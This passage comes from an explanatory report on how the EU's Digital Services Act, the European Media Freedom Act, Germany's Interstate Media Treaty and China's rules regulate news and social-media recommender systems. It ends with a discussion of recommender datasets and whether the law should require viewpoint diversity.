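Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 27 in full. A platform must describe the main parameters of its recommenders in plain language in its terms and conditions. The description must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the site where the ranked content appears.

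A platform can list its parameters without revealing its objective. A video platform could truthfully say that it uses each viewer's history and each video's popularity without mentioning that it combines them to maximise viewing time. Article 27 also does not require numerical weights, although these can matter a great deal, as in Germano and colleagues' model of likes and shares. A platform could raise the reward for a like from 2 points to 100 and keep the same description, that likes count for more than clicks.

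Regulators can find out more than the public. Under Article 40, they can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommenders. Such explanations could expose a harmful objective. But the experiments on social media feeds changed the rankings, so they provide no evidence that describing a ranking without changing it affects what people read or think.

### Assessing and reducing risks

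Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on media pluralism, civic discourse and elections, and companies must consider how the design of their recommenders contributes to them. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. It lists adapting the recommender as one such measure, but companies choose which measures to take. Independent auditors check compliance every year.

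These two articles come closest to regulating the objective, because a company that found its engagement ranking harmful to civic discourse might have to change it. There is also evidence for the mechanisms they address. In the experiments on social media feeds, showing people fewer hostile posts slightly reduced affective polarisation, and X's algorithm gave news outlets a much smaller share of the feed than chronological order did. But these results all come from American users, and the DSA doesn't set a threshold for how large an effect has to be.

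The system also depends on companies judging themselves. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and calls the picture "sobering". One difficulty is that a company can attribute a risk to something other than its ranking. If it blames fake accounts for a hostile political debate, it can delete them and leave the ranking's objective unchanged. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review of the platforms' second round of risk reports, therefore distinguishes structural risks from misuse.

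The Commission has begun to enforce the DSA against recommenders. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the more someone interacts with one type of video on TikTok, the more similar videos they get. The alleged harm from this feedback loop is to mental health, from repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a July finding about addictive design that also named personalised recommendations. Neither case shows whether the Commission would treat a narrow or polarising selection of news as a systemic risk.

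Another law could affect engagement objectives through consumer protection. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal concerns businesses' commercial practices towards consumers in general, so parts of it might eventually apply to newspapers that sell subscriptions. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

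### The option without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as their interests or behaviour.

A ranking without profiling can still pursue engagement. A platform that showed everyone the most-liked posts would probably comply, because it would not need to know anything about the reader. The models by Germano and colleagues and by Davidson and Ye show that whether such a ranking is less polarising depends on who likes posts.

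A chronological feed also complies with Article 38, but switching people to one did not measurably reduce polarisation in experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. The article is therefore easier to defend as a way to protect privacy and choice than as a way to reduce polarisation.

Design can also discourage people from choosing the non-profiled option. In March 2026 EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, filed a complaint about YouTube under Articles 27 and 38. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, adopted guidance on the subject in September. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to present the options equally, not to nudge people towards the profiled one, and to stop collecting data for profiling while the other is active. Stopping collection would interrupt the loop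 between a person's clicks and their profile, but it would not undo earlier effects, such as the algorithm leading people on X to follow activists.

### What the European Media Freedom Act adds

The European Media Freedom Act mainly protects news organisations from interference. Its key provisions took effect on 8 August 2025, according to informitv. Article 3 (text on EUR-Lex) requires governments to respect people's right to a plurality of independent media content, but does not require any single newspaper to provide that plurality. Article 4 forbids governments to interfere in editorial decisions. The Act defines editorial responsibility as control over both the selection and organisation of content, so the order of a newspaper's front page is probably protected even when editors leave it to an algorithm.

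Article 18 requires very large platforms to give news organisations reasons, and normally 24 hours to reply, before suspending or hiding their content for breaking the platform's terms. To qualify, an organisation must have declared, among other things, that it is editorially independent. Article 18 does not cover ordinary ranking changes, so a general change such as Facebook's reduction of political content in 2022, which caused newspapers to lose many views, would probably not trigger the procedure.

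From May 2027, Article 20 will let people change the default settings of devices and interfaces such as smart-TV home screens. It applies to services that offer programmes, meaning sound or moving images, so it won't cover the ranking of written articles.

### Germany's rules for intermediaries and public broadcasters

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, covers "media intermediaries". These are services, such as search engines, social networks and some news aggregators, that select and present other publishers' journalism without combining it into a complete publication of their own. The rules apply to services with more than a million monthly users in Germany. They do not apply to a newspaper that presents its own articles.

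As adopted in 2020, the treaty requires intermediaries to publish their central criteria for selecting and presenting content, including how they weight them. This is more specific than the DSA's "relative importance". Intermediaries with a particularly strong influence on the visibility of journalism also must not discriminate against it. Such an intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason, or if the criteria unfairly obstruct some publishers.

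Equal treatment doesn't guarantee variety. An aggregator that openly ranks by popularity could treat every publisher alike and still give small ones almost no exposure. Discrimination is also hard to prove without a record of all the articles an aggregator could have chosen, and the audits of Google News had no such record. The treaty gives regulators a reason to obtain these records.

EU law may limit the treaty's reach. In a 2023 case about an Austrian law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot impose general duties of this kind on online services based in another member state. Google, Meta and TikTok run their European businesses from Ireland.

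Public broadcasters have a more direct duty. The treaty instructs broadcasters such as ARD and ZDF to present as wide a range of topics and opinions as possible in a balanced way. Article 5 of the Media Freedom Act requires governments to ensure that public broadcasters offer a plurality of information and opinions. But these duties concern a broadcaster's output as a whole, and neither text specifies how varied one person's recommendations must be. ZDF could have a varied catalogue and still recommend only a narrow part of it to each viewer.

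### China's "mainstream" values

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, set a goal for online services in mainland China that use recommenders, including news sites. Companies must uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that supports the Communist Party's message. They must show such content prominently, such as on the first screen of a home page, in lists of trending topics and in pop-up windows. News services also need a licence and may carry news only from approved sources.

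The same rules include protections that critics of engagement-driven platforms want elsewhere. Companies must not design algorithms that encourage addiction and must let people switch off personalised recommendations. They must also publish the purpose of their algorithms, which Article 27 of the DSA does not clearly require. In November 2024, Chinese regulators began a campaign against "information cocoons", the Chinese counterpart of filter bubbles.

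A law can therefore weaken the pursuit of engagement and still serve state control. Recommendations may cover many subjects while omitting criticism of the government, and a measure such as RADio would not detect the omission if it compared them with an equally censored pool of articles. Regulating recommendations is also an effective way for Chinese regulators to influence what people open, given how strongly an article's position affected this in the experiments with recruited readers.

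### Data for building different recommenders

The law could also make editorial goals easier to pursue without prescribing them. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) argued that the datasets available to researchers favour engagement. They examined 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender. Of these, 98 used MIND, a dataset of clicks on Microsoft's MSN News from six weeks in 2019. Newspapers borrow the methods that did well in such research. Ekstra Bladet, for instance, trained its recommenders on its own data but used algorithms that researchers had developed on public datasets.

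Only 30 per cent of the articles in MIND are news, and all political stories share one category, so a recommender cannot learn from these labels whether a reader prefers one party. None of the four main public datasets has labels for viewpoint. Each covers between two weeks and three months, too short to observe slow changes in readers, and none includes a major election, when recommenders may matter more. In earlier research that van Drunen and Vrijenhoek cite, Ekstra Bladet's recommender increased the amount of soft news people read during a Danish election. Competitions reinforce the bias, because both Microsoft's contest and a 2024 contest based on Ekstra Bladet's data ranked entries by how well they predicted clicks.

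EU law on access to data does not fill this gap. The Data Governance Act promotes the reuse of public bodies' data but exempts public broadcasters. Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers data to study the risks of very large platforms, but probably not to build alternatives. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek therefore want governments to support new datasets, and suggest that public broadcasters publish them. Several would be needed, because political parties, social groups and public debates differ between countries and change over time.

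The proposal fits the evidence that viewpoints are hard to measure, but it would help researchers sooner than newsrooms. Swedish Radio built its ranking from editors' ratings without a public dataset. Someone would also have to label the viewpoints, and detailed records of what members of minorities read could threaten their privacy, as van Drunen and Vrijenhoek acknowledge.

### Should the law require diversity?

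The legal case for a requirement starts from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Under the case law that van Drunen and Vrijenhoek cite, the state is the "ultimate guarantor" of diversity in the media. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* describes a positive obligation to open up the media to different viewpoints. Governments have traditionally met this obligation with subsidies, limits on media ownership and public broadcasting. The argument is that it should extend to recommenders if they now determine which of the available views people encounter.

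There is also an economic argument for a rule that applies to every company. In the model by Rossi and colleagues, a larger quota for the other side reduces clicks, so a company that introduces one alone may lose its audience to competitors. A common rule would reduce that disadvantage. While the European Parliament was considering the DSA, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 called on its members to ensure exposure diversity, in *Regulation of recommender systems in the EU* (2021). It also wanted platforms to separate hosting from recommending. The final law provides for disclosure and choice but sets no diversity requirement.

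The main objection is that deciding which story comes first is part of editing. To enforce a quota of viewpoints, an authority would have to decide which viewpoints count, which ones each article expresses and how much space each deserves. A government could use any of these decisions to favour its allies. Even an honest regulator would have to choose between theories of democracy. Recital 77 of the Media Freedom Act reflects this concern, ruling out reading the Act as an incentive for governments to regulate the editorial content of the press.

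Supporters can reply that the requirement could apply only to platforms, which do not edit the posts they rank. This would let newspapers arrange their own pages, but the regulator would still have to classify their articles by viewpoint whenever a platform recommended them. Counting outlets instead would avoid most of this classification, although ten outlets can all make the same argument.

A more promising reply is to regulate the procedure. Each organisation could choose its own measure of diversity, publish its reasons and report the results. An organisation might choose a flattering measure, as RADio warns, but outsiders could then challenge the choice without a government deciding what readers should see.

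The evidence does not justify a viewpoint quota for newspapers, because studies of news sites have produced conflicting results on whether personalisation narrows what people read. A quota would also be the wrong way to reduce polarisation on social media, where showing people fewer hostile posts has worked better than showing them less from like-minded sources.
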